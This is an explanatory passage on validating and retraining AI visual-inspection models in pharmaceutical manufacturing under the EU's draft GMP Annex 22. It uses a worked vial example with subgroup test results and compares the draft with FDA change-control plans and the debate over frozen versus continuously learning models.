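Bhandari describes a similar problem that went unnoticed for longer. A client's AI tool rated the risk of production incidents, and the quality team approved each rating. A periodic review then found that one site had never received a high rating. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, and it scored incidents low when words such as "sterile" were missing, but this site did packaging. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but it shows how reviewers can approve every case and still miss a systematic error.

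In the vial example, the cause may be the process rather than the model. If the company recently sped up filling, the liquid may now contain more bubbles than when the company tested the model. The draft requires companies to monitor for such drift and to assess changes to the process as well as the model. Slowing the filling machine, or letting the vials stand before inspection, might solve the problem without retraining the model.

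#### Retraining offline

If that is not practical, the company opens a change request. Engineers copy the model to a separate system, a second inspector confirms the labels on the 2,000 images, and the engineers retrain the copy. Meanwhile, the approved version keeps running in the factory, and inspectors keep overriding its mistakes.

Because the test data must be independent, staff who have had access to the test vials should not take part in training the model. If the company cannot keep the two groups apart, someone who has had access may take part only alongside a colleague who has not. A factory with three experienced inspectors may want the same people to label test vials and report false rejects, but it is unclear from the draft whether reporting a false reject counts as taking part in training. The company also can't rephotograph a returned vial for the final test, because the model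 has already learned from that vial.

The company has set two criteria for defects. The model must catch at least 95 percent overall and at least 90 percent of each type:

| Test vials | Approved version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks and other container faults, caught | 582 of 600 (97%) | 594 of 600 (99%) |
| Fibers and dark particles, caught | 285 of 300 (95%) | 288 of 300 (96%) |
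| Glass particles, caught | 93 of 100 (93%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |
| All defects, caught | 960 of 1,000 (96%) | 964 of 1,000 (96.4%) |
| Good vials, wrongly rejected | 80 of 4,000 (2%) | 20 of 4,000 (0.5%) |

The retrained model makes a quarter as many false rejects and catches slightly more defects overall, but it fails the test because it misses too many glass particles. Glass particles and bubbles can both appear as bright specks, and the corrections trained the model to ignore bright specks. This problem is visible because the draft requires results by subgroup. A review of the heatmaps might also have revealed it, if they showed that the glass had little influence on the model's output.

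The feedback was one-sided. Inspectors examined only vials that the model had rejected or could not classify confidently, so they could report false rejects but almost never a defect in a vial that the model had confidently accepted. All 2,000 corrections pushed the model toward accepting more vials. The company could balance this by having inspectors examine a random sample of accepted vials and by adding images of known defects to the training data.

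The company must document and investigate the failed test. Engineers then add images of glass to the training data and retrain the model. For the next test, the company prepares new vials, to avoid fitting the model to the old ones, and doubles the number with glass particles. The draft calls for enough test data to give adequate statistical confidence but sets no figure. Even the approved version had not clearly shown that it met the 90 percent criterion, because catching 93 of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 86 to 97 percent. The new version catches 190 of 200, which raises the lower end of that range to about 91 percent.

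The company also cannot set the criteria for the new version below what the earlier process achieved, but it is less clear whether that process is the original manual inspection or the previous version of the model. If it is manual inspection, the standard is 90 percent for each defect. If it is the previous version, the standard is higher, and the company could not accept slightly worse detection of fibers in return for far fewer false rejects.

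#### Approval and release

The quality department reviews the reason for the change, the test results and the explanations, and approves the new version. Engineers lock this version so they can detect unauthorized changes, and install it between batches so that a single version inspects each batch. They keep the old version in case they need to restore it. Inspectors learn what has changed, and the company monitors the reject rate and the sample of accepted vials. The Qualified Person can then certify the next batch based on tests that apply to the model version that inspected it.

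### What would happen if the model learned at once

If the model instead learned from each correction immediately, the first override at 10:40 would change how it inspected the next vial. By the end of the batch, it would have changed 400 times. The company's test results would apply only to the version used before 10:40. No one would have approved the later versions, and two identical vials from the same batch could get different results.

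This could put patients at risk by letting more glass through. If 20 vials in each batch contained glass particles, the approved version would miss 1.4 of them on average, while a model that had learned from bubbles alone could end up like the failed version, which would miss 3.6. As in the transformer example, the people using the system would mostly notice the improvement.

An investigation would also be harder. If a hospital found glass in a vial six months later, the company would have to know which of the 400 versions had inspected it. Saving every version would let the company reconstruct the mistake, but it would not show before release that the version worked.

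The Qualified Person would then lack the ongoing assurance that the rules require. Testing the model at the end of each batch would help only if the company held the batch until the test was complete. Even then, the final version's results would not cover earlier versions.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can allow planned updates to AI in medical devices without a new application for each one. In December 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to approve *predetermined change control plans*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

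Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has examined the same idea in a workshop. Its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* notes that AI devices are likely to need relatively frequent updates after they go on the market, and that their outputs depend on the data and the setting in which people use them.

These plans apply to products such as software that reads X-rays, not to a camera in a drug factory. Mondaq's *Advancing AI Adoption in Manufacturing Under the Existing FDA EMA Frameworks*, a webinar notice, says US factories follow general manufacturing regulations that do not specifically address AI, and considers those regulations flexible enough. The US regulations also make a quality control unit responsible for approving batches, whereas EU law requires a named Qualified Person.

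Drug manufacturing does have something similar for changes in general. In the US, a manufacturer can submit a *comparability protocol*, which sets out a planned change with its tests and acceptance criteria. If the FDA approves the protocol, the company can usually make the change later with less regulatory review. The EU equivalent is the *post-approval change management protocol*. In an interview in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, chair of EMA's inspectors' group, says the EU's revised rules on changes to authorized medicines now provide a legal basis for this and other tools. He adds that such tools usually depend on a detailed understanding of the product and process.

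Both protocols cover changes to what regulators have approved in a medicine's authorization. Retraining the vial model might not change any of that. If it doesn't, the company assesses and approves the retraining itself, and government inspectors examine the records later. The weeks of delay then come from the company's own testing, which would still be needed under a protocol agreed with the regulator.

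A company could still write its own plan in advance, much like the one a provider can make under the AI Act, and nothing in the draft annex appears to prevent this. For the vial model, the plan could also specify how many examples of each defect engineers must add and how they will obtain new test vials. The company would then not have to argue over the criteria every time, and would find it harder to lower them after seeing the results. But the draft requires companies to evaluate every change and fully justify any decision not to retest, so the plan could not authorize the model to learn in production.

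### Do frozen models waste expert knowledge?

Many manufacturers think the draft is too restrictive. At the February meeting, industry associations asked for more flexibility, such as being allowed to use generative AI in critical work under strong risk controls. Paris reports that many who commented on the draft opposed outright bans on particular technologies. They wanted the rules to depend on what a model is used for and how the company controls it.

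The best argument against frozen models, from the experts' point of view, is that experts have to keep correcting an error everyone already understands. Suppose the company makes five batches a week and needs six weeks to approve a new version. In that time, inspectors will return another 12,000 good vials, which takes 100 hours at 30 seconds each. People who spend their days overruling the same mistake may stop looking closely. They may also stop reporting it, as the pulp mill operators expected to do if nothing came of their feedback. The process also keeps drifting while the model is frozen.

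The same six weeks show why regulators are cautious. If the company had installed the failed version immediately, it would have missed about 66 more vials containing glass over 30 batches. The example is designed to make the first correction harmful. Another correction might have been safe, but the company could only find out by testing it.

EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the program for an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, contains the regulators' questions about this problem. They asked how to validate a model that adapts, and how to manage risk where defects are hard to detect but could seriously harm patients. They also asked how safeguards can remain effective when the model changes, whether human review is enough to ensure accuracy and accountability, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for such models whatever the safeguards. For generative AI, they were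 concerned about invented data and incorrect recommendations.

These questions were still open, and the workshop may lead to a less restrictive text. Cuddy said in May that the drafting group was considering judging a model by its impact on product quality and patients, and by how well a company can reduce the risks, rather than by whether it is deterministic. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned the presentations on all six topics to speakers from industry and professional associations, so regulators heard the case for flexibility in detail.

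A change of this kind would probably help generative AI in lower-risk tasks more than the vial model. Vial inspection directly affects patients, so a rule based on impact would still require strong evidence for every version. To preserve its inspectors' knowledge without using untested versions on real products, the company could let a second model learn from their corrections every day in a shadow release. Engineers could freeze and test a copy each month, and the company would release it only if it passed. The draft does not discuss this arrangement, but it restricts models used in critical applications, and the second model would not make any decisions.

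Speed matters more when an inspector reports the opposite error, such as the model accepting a vial that contains glass. Waiting six weeks for a new version would be unacceptable, but the company can stop using the model, hold the affected batches and return to manual inspection that day, provided it still has enough inspectors who can do the job.
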